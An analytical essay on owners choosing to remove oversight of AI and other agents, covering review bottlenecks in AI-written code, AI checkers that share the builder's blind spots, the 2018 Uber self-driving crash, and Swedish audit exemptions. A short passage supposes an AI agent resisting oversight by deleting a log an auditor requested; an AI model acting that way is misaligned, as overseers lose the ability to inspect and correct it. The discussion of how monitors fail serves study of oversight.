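# When owners remove the monitoring of AI operations to gain speed and cut costs

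## Why owners pay for monitoring, and why AI makes it look expensive

Organizations that hand work to AI systems usually keep some way of checking it. An engineer reads new code before it goes live, or a compliance officer signs off on a change to a product. As AI systems get faster, these checks can take longer than the work itself, and some companies have cut them back or dropped them. When the owners make that decision, the people entitled to supervise are choosing to supervise less, and no one is evading them. This raises the question of whether anything has gone wrong.

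The vocabulary for this question comes largely from economics. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people, the principals, engage someone else, the agent, to act for them and give the agent some power to decide. In a company, the principals are the owners, together with the board or managers who act for them. One person can hold both positions, as a chief technology officer does by being the shareholders' agent and standing in for the principal toward the engineers and software below. An AI agent is an AI system that acts as an agent in this sense.

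Monitoring is anything that lets a principal see or stop what an agent does, such as a review step, a regular report or an audit. Jensen and Meckling also count budget limits and operating rules. An approval gate is a strict form of monitoring in which work stops until someone permits it to continue. Approved removal occurs when the principals themselves decide to end or reduce monitoring, as opposed to an agent obstructing it. Drift is an organization's movement away from what its principals direct, or would direct if they saw what it does. That last clause leaves open whether anything the owners approved can count as drift.

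### What a check is worth

Jensen and Meckling start with a manager who owns the whole firm and so bears the full cost of a plush office. Once outsiders hold 5% of the shares, each dollar spent on the office costs the manager only 95 cents, and the temptation to spend grows as the manager's stake shrinks. The outside shareholders can pay to monitor the manager. The manager can also pay to reassure them, for instance by contracting for an outside audit, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. Even with both, some of the manager's decisions will still diverge from the shareholders' interests, and the cost of that divergence is called the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

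Their model puts the trade-off in one line. Suppose the firm would be worth V̄ if the manager took no perks at all. The perks cost F, which depends on the amount M spent on monitoring and on the manager's ownership share α. The firm is then worth

V = V̄ − F(M, α) − M.

More monitoring lowers F, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Spending on monitoring therefore raises the value of the firm only while the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of loss. If each audit costs $10,000, and the first would stop $50,000 of waste, the second another $15,000 and the third another $4,000, a sensible owner buys two audits and accepts the remaining waste.

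That owner has deliberately accepted some loss. Jensen and Meckling regard such loss as unavoidable and object to calling it inefficient, because that compares the firm with a world in which obedience costs nothing. They say the economist Harold Demsetz called this error the "Nirvana" form of analysis. On their account, an owner who drops a check may be doing what a careful owner should, if the check has become more expensive or the loss it prevents has shrunk.

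This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that investors can estimate, without systematic error, how much loss monitoring prevents. In practice, monitoring is often the best source for that estimate, so an owner who has stopped monitoring may have trouble learning that the estimate is out of date. The second is that agency costs fall entirely on the owner who set up the relationship, which is why Jensen and Meckling trust the owner to keep them low. When an unchecked error harms a customer or bystander, the owner can save money by removing monitoring that prevented more loss overall than it cost.

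### The bottleneck arithmetic

If a job needs 100 hours of work and 10 hours of review, review takes up 9% of the total, and a manager who abolished it would save little time. If AI then cuts the work to 5 hours, review takes up 67% of the total, and abolishing it makes the job three times as fast. Yet the review still takes 10 hours and may well catch the same mistakes as before.

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967 as a limit on what faster hardware can achieve. If a new tool speeds up a fraction p of a job by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by

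S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

In the example, p is 100/110 and s is 20, so the whole job goes about 7.3 times as fast. An AI that did the work instantly would make the job only 11 times as fast, because the ten hours of review would remain. Removing the review would make the job 22 times as fast with the existing AI.

*When AI builds itself* (2026) reports this effect at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. The paper cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, but it cites Amdahl's law and describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

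*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) offers a simple model of why review does not speed up along with the work. In the model, a person has to inspect at least some fixed fraction of whatever the AI produces. A more reliable AI lowers the fraction, but twice the output still means twice the checking. The fraction could in principle fall to zero for an AI that its users trusted completely, but Liang adds that learning how far to trust it takes experience in proportion to the output. The main way to avoid this is to use a check that a machine can run, such as a test suite or a formal proof, which is often possible for code but mostly not for strategy or design.

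Better AI can make human checking more expensive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyzes AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, argues that the cost of verifying very accurate output may rise because errors become rarer and human inspectors are disproportionately bad at spotting rare things. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate.

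AI agents that act continuously pose a further difficulty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of letters and meeting requests an hour. If she approves each action, she is again making every decision herself and loses the time she meant to save. The paper proposes that she set rules and conditions for escalation beforehand and inspect the results afterwards, which is still monitoring in Jensen and Meckling's broad sense.

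Delay makes monitoring more expensive. In the example, one reviewer could once keep up with ten people doing the work. With AI, a single worker finishes two jobs in the time the reviewer needs to check one, so the rest wait. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models review as a queue, using standard results from queueing theory. One factor in the average wait is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use. It equals 1 when they are busy half the time and 9 when they are busy 90% of the time. An hour spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so as unexamined work builds up, reviewers in this model do best to check only the drafts that seem riskier and to spend less time on each.

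The same model also shows that the bottleneck arithmetic leaves out rework. Errors that escape review have to be fixed later, often by the same people. Suppose the ten-hour review lowers the chance of a faulty job by 20 percentage points and a fault takes 100 hours to fix. The review then saves 20 hours on average for every 10 it takes, so skipping it slows the company down, however large a share of the schedule it fills. If AI also cuts each repair to 5 hours, the same ten-hour review saves only one hour on average, and an owner who counts only repair time should drop it. Quick repair is therefore a much better argument for removing a check than the check's growing share of the schedule, but it applies only to errors that somebody notices and can undo.

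### Two kinds of warning sign

Outsiders who want to know whether an organization has drifted have traditionally looked for conduct that benefits the agent at the principal's expense. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) gives an influential account of one form, empire-building. Managers gain power from the resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales, so they have reason to grow a firm past its best size. They also have reason to keep free cash flow, the cash left over once a firm has funded every project worth funding. Paying it out would reduce the resources they control and send them back to investors, who would scrutinize the next project. Jensen's main example is the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. The ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. The industry kept exploring for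 oil at returns below the cost of capital, and its managers bought companies in retailing and office equipment. Hoarded cash and odd acquisitions are motive-based signs, which count as evidence of drift because someone inside stands to gain.

The inference is weaker when the agent has nothing to gain, and an AI agent draws no salary and is not waiting for a promotion. Baum and colleagues argue that the vocabulary of principal and agent carries over to AI well enough, but that the assumption that the agent has interests of its own does not. They replace that assumption with dispositions that the system has inherited or developed and that depart from what the principal specified. Such a system might still overspend or expand unnecessarily, but asking who benefits would not reveal it. This doubt does not apply to the human managers who still run these companies, since a manager whose bonus depends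 on output profits from a missing review.

Resistance to oversight is another kind of warning sign. An agent resists oversight when it obstructs an inspection, withholds information or delays a correction, and an overseer can recognize this without knowing why the agent does it. If an agent deletes a log that an auditor has asked for, the auditor has cause for alarm whether the reason was money, a habit left over from training or nothing anyone can identify. But the sign can appear only when an overseer is trying to look, so it is less useful when owners have approved the removal of monitoring.

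### Four changes that people confuse

"They took the humans out of the loop" can describe at least four events. A company may remove a check outright, so that code that once waited for a reviewer is now merged without review. It may replace the check with another, such as an automated classifier. It may leave the rule alone while volume grows, so that the same reviewers cover a smaller share of the output. Or it may keep the check in name only, with a reviewer who still clicks "approve" but no longer reads the output.

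A replacement check is worth less if it tends to miss the same errors that the worker makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets this out for software that AI systems both write and test. If the builder introduces a flaw in 10% of jobs, and the checker independently misses 20% of flaws, then 2% of jobs go out with an undetected flaw. But a checker from the same family of models, with much the same training data, may accept the same mistakes the builder made. If it misses 20% of flaws planted by someone else but three times as many of the builder's own, 6% of jobs go out with an undetected flaw. Ghanem proposes measuring that ratio directly, because using a separate team or a different vendor no longer guarantees independence. The evidence so far covers pairs of AI-written programs and models that judge other models, and Ghanem calls the wider claim about building, defending and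 testing together a hypothesis. Conventional analysis tools and formal proofs can restore independence for the faults they cover.

Thinning needs no decision at all. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share φ of outputs that a firm can check:

φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) · V/(κG)}.

Here m is the share of checking that machines can scale up, V is the human capacity available, κ is the human effort each output needs, and G is the number of outputs. If m is 0.2 and the firm has enough people to do half of the human checking, it checks 60% of its output. If output then doubles and the firm hires no one, it checks only 40%. Higher quality may not offset such growth. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

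All of this can happen in one company at once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer within a year. The firm met the goal in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

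| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

On these figures, human reviewers handled more changes than ever, but the number of changes that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. This pattern is what one would expect if review had become partly a formality, though reviewers may still have read the code they approved without comment.

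The share of code changes that engineers later had to reverse stayed flat or fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that reversals are a coarse measure that misses outages and code that is hard to maintain. The chief technology officer's target, the number of merged pull requests, measured speed but not the change in who was reviewing the code.

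It is harder to say who decided on that change. Somebody in charge must have chosen to route some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the period. But the earlier decline in human coverage followed from an output target, and may have happened without anyone deciding on it. Removing a check, replacing it or reducing its coverage counts as an approved removal if the principals chose it, or saw coverage falling and let it continue. A check that exists in name only is different, because its owners may believe they still have it.

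## Uber's removal of the second operator from its self-driving test cars

In the fall of 2017, the ride-hailing company Uber cut the number of people in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one. About five months later, on March 18, 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, investigated the crash for 20 months. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the management decisions before the crash as well as the crash itself, so this approved removal is unusually well documented.

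### Two jobs become one

The cars belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), a division founded in 2015 to develop automated driving. ATG's software drove the cars along routes mapped in advance, while an operator in the driver's seat watched the road and took over in an emergency. A second operator in the passenger seat tracked the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual for the engineers. During September and October 2017, ATG gave both jobs to the operator in the driver's seat.

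ATG told the NTSB that removing the second operator was an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles. With one operator per car, the same staff can crew twice as many cars. ATG added that a new tablet had simplified logging by letting the operator record an event with one or two touches. Shortly after the crash, Uber had explained the change differently. A spokeswoman told CityLab (2018) that the company had found it could do the second person's note-taking from the car's logs once the car was back at base, and that keeping the car safe had never been that person's role.

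Two former operators told CityLab that Uber had removed the second person too early. One of them, Ryan Kelley, said that his co-pilots used to watch the sidewalks for anyone about to step into traffic, and that having someone else in the car kept the person at the wheel alert. Uber had dismissed both men for safety violations, and Kelley was bitter about it, so they were not neutral witnesses. But the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* partly supports their account. It lists the co-pilot's duties as identifying abnormal driving, calling out road signs, helping to navigate and talking to the base. Calling out road signs requires looking at the road at least part of the time. The tablet replaced the co-pilot's note-taking, but ATG did not replace the extra watching.

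The NTSB attributes the decision to ATG without naming a manager. ATG's leaders directed the operators and the cars, but they also answered to Uber's chief executive and shareholders. Business Insider, citing documents and half a dozen employees, reported that the head of ATG, Eric Meyhofer, wanted to show Uber's new chief executive impressive figures, such as miles driven. The fleet reached its first million automated miles in September 2017 and its second by December. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) relays a *New York Times* report that Uber went ahead with the cut to one operator despite some employees' safety concerns.

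If these accounts are right, people inside ATG stood to gain from reduced monitoring, and an outsider looking for signs of such a motive might have found some. The driving software had no interest in being monitored less and did nothing to bring the change about.

### The other protections

Losing a second operator matters less in a car with several other working protections. ATG had weakened or never built most of them.

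The test car, a Volvo XC90, came from the factory with a system that warns of a coming collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. The system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever ATG's software was driving. Volvo and ATG considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming perfect sensors and trying 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three.

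ATG's own software held off braking for one second if avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 meters per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt onset of braking. ATG called this "action suppression" and used it to avoid violent stops for false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car braked if it could still prevent the crash within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, and it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The design therefore relied on the operator in an emergency, and ATG had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

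ATG also had few people whose job was to notice such a combination. It had a technical team for system safety, but no corporate safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to the risks of road testing. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also the safety manager.

Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but ATG told the NTSB that supervisors spot-checked the video infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG identified 18 operators on video who had broken the rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Because the checks usually followed reports, and the second operator was best placed to report phone use, removing that operator probably weakened the video checks as well.

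The car's cameras recorded the entire crash trip, and nothing in the car prevented a supervisor from watching the video and seeing where the operator was looking.

Arizona did not provide the missing oversight either. It required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that investigators asked whether state bodies had sought safety information from the developers and learned that nobody had collected any.

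### A warning five days earlier

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations at ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives and lawyers about the program's safety. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a co-driver back in each vehicle. He also wanted a smaller fleet. The news site The Information published the email that December and, according to Fortune (2018), checked its claims with current and former employees.

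The accident rate Miller gave is far higher than the rate in ATG's records, which list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, 33 of them cases where another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have counted minor damage, or accidents during manual driving, that the records exclude. Executives reportedly ignored the email, though they had only five days to act on it before the crash. Still, the objection to single operators had reached people who could have reversed the decision.

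### The crash

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, and the software had been driving continuously for about 19 minutes. Herzberg was crossing the road away from any crosswalk, and the software made no allowance for jaywalking. It classified her at different moments as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never as a pedestrian, and each time the label changed it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane.

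| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and labels her a vehicle; speed 44 mph | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
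| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path; recognizes an emergency and starts the one-second pause | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control; speed 39 mph | Steers left |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB found that she looked down toward the bottom of the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, and in the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she had not used it for 19 minutes.

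The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails. The operator had completed this loop 73 times in automated mode.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said ATG contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

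That statement does not mention the second operator, but two of the report's findings do. In one, the NTSB accepts that the tablet made the work simpler, but adds that removing the second operator put more demands on the one who remained and "reduced the safety redundancies that would have minimized the risks" of testing on public roads. In the other, it finds that ATG rarely used its means of checking on operators, and that the harm from this was "exacerbated by its decision to remove the second vehicle operator". On the NTSB's account, the removal was one condition among several and made an existing weakness worse.

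The NTSB also describes the second operator as someone who could spot a hazard and act on it, and whose presence reminded the driver of the job. The reminder may have mattered most in Tempe, where the driver was watching television, which would have been much harder beside a colleague. The extra work of logging had not overloaded her, since she had left the tablet alone for most of the trip.

Even so, the report does not show that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. The evidence for the technical protections is better. In addition to Volvo's simulation, ATG ran one using its September 2018 software, which recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The NTSB offers no such estimate for a second operator, who might have been looking at a laptop at the critical moment. The 18 phone violations do not settle the question, because they cover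 months with two operators and months with one, and the report does not separate them. Raj Rajkumar, who leads autonomous-vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University, told CityLab that spotting Herzberg half a second earlier might have been enough. He saw the lack of a second operator as a problem, but he was speaking long before the NTSB published its data.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, saw complacency in the company itself. In a statement attached to the report, he wrote that ATG had dropped the observer because testing was going so well and the logging had become easier. If he is right, ATG judged the second operator's value from results achieved with two operators in the car. This is the difficulty with Jensen and Meckling's assumption that owners can estimate what monitoring prevents. Their other assumption, that the owner bears the loss from a bad estimate, also fails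 here, because ATG gained the extra test capacity and the person killed was a bystander.

### What ATG put back

ATG halted road testing the day after the crash and resumed it nine months later, on December 20, 2018, with two operators in every car. The passenger-seat operator's job now explicitly included watching the road and the driving system. A new camera tracked the gaze of the operator at the wheel. If that operator looked away for several seconds, the camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

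ATG reversed its technical choices as well. It changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, so that Volvo's system could stay on. The engineers could solve the incompatibility between the systems once the company decided that they should. ATG also dropped the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. It reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. A separate safety department took over operator training and operational safety, and any employee could now ask for a halt to testing.

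Most of what ATG had removed was therefore fairly simple to restore, but ATG restored it under much easier conditions. It had removed the second operator to run more cars, and it restored the position when it was testing on a single one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It is unknown whether ATG would have kept two operators in each car of a large fleet. Engadget's *Uber puts self-driving cars back on the road in scaled-down test* (2018) reported that, as ATG prepared to restart, some employees were still saying it was cutting corners to reach milestones and keep up with competitors.

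Other companies did not have to use a second operator. Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018 that called for a second person in the car above 25 mph, unless the company could show enhanced training for a single operator. The guidance was voluntary, though every developer testing in the state was using two operators by November 2019. Arizona had not changed its rules by then, so a developer there could still test the way Uber had. Sumwalt (2019), the NTSB's chairman, told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests.

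The management changes were also much slower than the return of the second operator. ATG was building a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks and checking that protections against them work, and expected to finish it in 2024. In November 2019 the NTSB said only that the plan, together with closer supervision of operators, "begins to address" the deficiencies behind the crash.

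## Small companies that stopped having their accounts audited

The Tempe crash happened once, so nobody can compare it with the same trip made by two operators. Researchers can make a better comparison with audits of small companies, because hundreds of thousands of owners have dropped them while others have kept them. In an audit, an outside accountant examines a company's books and reports whether they are accurate. Britain, Sweden and most other European countries now let small companies go without one, mainly to save them money.

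If companies without an audit have worse accounts, the reason may be that careless owners are more likely to drop the audit, which economists call selection. Or owners may become careless once nobody checks their accounts. Both can happen at once. Bringing back the audit would help with a decline caused by its removal, but under pure selection the accounts were just as bad when an auditor was checking them.

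### Credit ratings in Britain

Britain required all private companies to have an audit until 1994, when it began to exempt small ones (Dedman and Kausar, *The impact of voluntary audit on credit ratings*, 2013). The exemption at first covered companies with annual sales of up to £90,000, and by 2004 the ceiling had reached £5.6 million. The government raised the size limits again for accounting periods starting on or after April 6, 2025 (PKF Smith Cooper, *Company size threshold increase*, 2026). The limits are now 50 employees, £7.5 million in assets and £15 million in sales, according to a comparison of European rules by the Swedish small-business lobby Företagarna (*Höjd gräns för revisionsplikt skulle spara företagen miljardbelopp*, 2026). The accounting firm THP reports that a further government consultation, which opened in September 2026, also covers audit exemptions.

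In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), Lennox and Pittman used the change from compulsory to voluntary audits as a natural experiment. When the law requires every company to have an auditor, a lender learns nothing from a company having one. *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article from Singapore's accountants' institute (ISCA), describes this as a hidden drawback of compulsory audits, because they conceal which companies would have chosen one anyway. Once audits are voluntary, an owner who keeps paying for one shows a willingness to be checked.

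To isolate that effect, Lennox and Pittman looked at companies that had an audit both before and after it became voluntary. The audit gave lenders the same assurance as before, and the only new information was that the owners had chosen it. These companies' credit ratings rose. The ratings of companies that dropped the audit fell, which Lennox and Pittman attribute both to the bad signal sent by avoiding an audit and to the loss of the assurance an audit provides.

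The upgrades are therefore good evidence that outsiders treat the choice as information about the company. The downgrades are harder to interpret, because they reflect both that information and the loss of the assurance an audit provides. Neither result shows that any company's conduct changed, since a credit rating is an outside judgment and can fall while the company keeps its books exactly as before. The signal would also weaken if every company in an industry dropped the same check at once, because a lender could then learn little about any one of them from its choice.

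### Who dropped the audit in Sweden

Swedish law has regulated company audits since 1895. From 1983 every new limited company had to have a qualified auditor, because parliament wanted help against tax fraud and other economic crime. In the 1990s the government refused to exempt small companies, saying that crime would increase and that the cost of an audit did not justify an exemption. A later government reversed that position because it wanted to reduce paperwork for businesses. The exemption took effect on November 1, 2010.

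A company may now go without an auditor unless, two years in a row, it exceeds at least two of three limits: three employees, SEK 1.5 million in assets and SEK 3 million in sales (about €271,000 at 2026 exchange rates). About 250,000 companies, or 70% of the total, initially qualified. An existing company can drop its auditor only if the shareholders' meeting writes the decision into the articles of association, so the owners formally approve the removal.

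Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, evaluated the reform in *Avskaffandet av revisionsplikten för små aktiebolag* (2017) and found that the results differed from the government's forecasts in several ways.

| | Forecast before the reform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible companies without an audit | 40% in the long run | About 60% by the end of 2015 |
| Average audit fee saved per year | About SEK 14,000 | About SEK 10,000 |
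| Price of audits | Lower | About 10% lower by 2016 than if it had kept pace with similar services |
| Company growth | Faster | Slower in companies that dropped the audit |
| Economic crime | No significant effect | Unclear overall |

Dropping the audit saved the average company a fee equal to just under 1% of its sales. In 2015, the roughly 175,000 active companies that had dropped it saved about SEK 1.75 billion in total. Owners also saved the time they had spent helping the auditor, though Riksrevisionen considered the available estimate of that time unreliable.

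Small and new companies were the most likely to go without an audit. So were hairdressers, beauty salons and laundries, 77% of which had none, compared with an average of 60% across all industries. Riksrevisionen found this worrying because customers in such trades often pay in cash and the authorities regard the risk of tax evasion as high. But 67% of software firms and 66% of veterinary practices also had no audit, and a wish to hide cash sales can hardly explain those figures. Many of these owners probably just thought an audit was poor value for a tiny business.

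### Slower growth, or smaller numbers in the books

Companies that dropped the audit in 2011 grew by about 2.1% a year on average, and those that kept it by 5.4%. This is weak evidence that dropping the audit slowed growth, because the two groups had begun to diverge after 2009, before any of them could drop it. Some owners may have dropped the audit because their companies were already growing slowly.

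Riksrevisionen therefore made a second comparison, in which it looked for "twins" that had kept the audit for each company that dropped it. Twins had to be in the same industry and have similar sales, assets, staff numbers, profitability and tax payments up to 2010. This left about 11,000 companies, of which 26% had dropped the audit. Riksrevisionen then compared how much each group had changed since 2010, which also removes the effect of any difference between the groups that stayed constant, even if nobody recorded it.

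Even so, sales at the companies without an audit were about 5% lower in the first year than at the matched companies that kept one. After four years, their sales were almost 10% lower and they had about 9% fewer employees. Between 2011 and 2015 they paid nearly 7% less corporate tax. Their profit margins did not improve, although saving the audit fee should have raised them slightly. Their chances of survival were almost the same, at 84% against 85%.

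Riksrevisionen offers three explanations. The owners may have been less ambitious. They may have gone without the advice their auditors used to give. Or they may have underreported their business to pay less tax, which Swedish officials call shrinking. If a salon with sales of SEK 1,000,000 and costs of SEK 900,000 leaves a tenth of both out of its books, its accounts show sales of SEK 900,000, costs of SEK 810,000 and the same 10% margin. Nothing in the accounts looks odd, but the salon pays less corporate tax and possibly less payroll tax and VAT.

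Riksrevisionen favors this third explanation, mainly because the gap opened in the first year. The timing is evidence against the explanation about missing advice, which would probably take longer to affect sales. It is weaker evidence against a change in ambition. An owner who plans to retire in 2012 may drop the auditor in 2011 and take on less work the same year, and matching companies on their results up to 2010 would not detect the plan. Riksrevisionen considers it unlikely that this describes most of the companies, since the groups had developed so similarly until then.

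The unchanged margins do not show whether the companies evaded tax either, because a salon that really served a tenth fewer customers could show the same pattern. Officials at the Swedish Tax Agency also doubted that audited companies cheat less. They told Riksrevisionen that the big tax losses come from things that do not appear in the books, such as undeclared labor. In its formal reply, *Riksrevisionens rapport om avskaffandet av revisionsplikten för små aktiebolag* (2018), the government called slower growth a weak indicator of tax evasion and said a proper test would have to control for more factors.

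The matched comparison is still much better evidence of causation than the British credit ratings, because it tracks changes in the companies' accounts. Dropping the audit probably changed something, but the comparison cannot show whether the companies shrank or only reported less.

The sums are small for the owner in either case. A company with sales of SEK 1.2 million and a profit margin of 6%, both close to the median in Riksrevisionen's data, would lose about SEK 7,000 of profit a year if its sales really fell by 10% and its margin stayed the same. It would save a fee of about SEK 10,000, leaving the owner about SEK 3,000 better off. If sales fall only on paper, the owner keeps the profit and saves the fee, and the public loses the tax. The government had forecast that the reform would cost SEK 1.3 billion a year in tax revenue, though the next government called such estimates very uncertain.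 As at Uber, people outside the company may have borne much of the harm from the owner's decision.

### More errors and fewer warnings

After the reform, the share of annual reports that the Swedish Companies Registration Office sent back for formal defects, such as a missing signature or income statement, rose from about 6% to almost 9%. Officials there told Riksrevisionen that the defects were most common in new companies without an auditor. The office used to send its correction notices to the company's auditor too, and the auditor would often help fix the problem. The government pointed out in its reply that the figures include companies that still had an audit, and that the share fell between 2016 and 2017.

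More serious errors are harder to count. In 2016, the credit bureau UC found about 4,000 annual reports with sums that did not add up, compared with 2,500 the year before. The reform was five years old by then, so such a large one-year increase probably had other causes too. The Companies Registration Office had stopped checking whether balance sheets added up. If its staff noticed a wrong total, they still registered the report and passed it on to credit bureaus and other authorities.

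Auditors in Sweden must also report suspected crimes. Officials at the Economic Crime Authority, who had no complete statistics, said it received about 300 such reports a year before the reform and almost none afterwards. The size of the fall is surprising, since all the bigger companies and 40% of the exempt ones still had auditors. One possible reason is that the companies auditors used to report were especially keen to drop their auditors. The number of critical audit reports sent to the Tax Agency also fell, from about 5,000 a year to 1,500. Investigators now learn of many cases from a bankruptcy trustee, after the company has failed.

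This evidence does not establish that crime increased. The employers' organization Svenskt Näringsliv (2016) noted that tax and accounting crimes together fell about 11% between 2009 and 2015, even though the number of limited companies rose about 20%. Tax crimes fell 35%, while accounting crimes rose 32%. The organization accepted that these figures alone could not support firm conclusions, but saw no marked rise in economic crime. If the figures count reported crimes, however, they would tend to fall when auditors stopped reporting, even if companies committed just as many crimes as before.

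The Economic Crime Authority examined 325 reports of suspected crime in limited companies from two months of 2015. It found that a much larger share of the companies without auditors than of those with auditors had been set up to commit crimes. Selection can explain the whole difference, since someone who founds a company to launder money has good reason to avoid an auditor. Compulsory audits might still make such a company harder to use for crime, but Brå, the national crime prevention council, thought that auditors' main function was to keep well-meaning owners from being careless or misunderstanding the rules.

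### The replacement check

In place of the audit, the government gave the Tax Agency SEK 40 million a year and a new power to inspect a company's records before the company filed its tax return. It hoped this would prevent bookkeeping errors and so protect tax revenue.

The agency made about 2,100 of these inspections a year, half of them in limited companies. They reached less than 2.5% of new limited companies, and the agency chose the companies at random, whether or not they had an auditor. Inspectors explained the rules and asked owners to correct mistakes. They did not fine anyone, change a tax bill or look for evasion. The agency later found practically the same rate of errors in the tax returns of businesses it had inspected and businesses it had not.

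The new inspections were budgeted as a replacement for the audit but did very little of what the audit had done. The companies' tax returns also included a question about whether an auditor had examined the accounts, which was supposed to help the agency decide which companies to check. According to Riksrevisionen, the agency did not use the answers because it had no way to verify them. The agency told the government that it considered the answers but gave them little weight.

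### Why Sweden has not brought the audit back

Riksrevisionen concluded that the reform had done more harm than good and recommended making audits compulsory again. The government declined in its 2018 reply. It doubted the evidence on tax evasion and argued that most EU countries exempt much larger companies and that Sweden had too few auditors to bring audits back quickly. It preferred to rely partly on a new digital filing service, which automatically catches most formal defects and wrong totals but cannot find sales that the owner never recorded.

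The shortage of auditors is partly a consequence of the reform. Their number was already falling before 2010 and fell faster afterwards. The number of companies without an auditor kept growing and reached about 500,000 by 2023, including inactive ones, according to *Yttrande över Bolag och brott* (2023), an opinion from Regelrådet, the council that reviews the cost of new regulations. The opinion responded to a government inquiry into how criminals use companies. The inquiry took no position on bringing audits back, but drafted rules under which existing companies would not need an auditor until after 2029. Critics who attached a separate statement to the inquiry cited a cost of up to SEK 11 billion a year. Regelrådet also noted the inquiry's concern that compulsory audits are a blunt tool, because honest companies would pay for the misconduct of a few.

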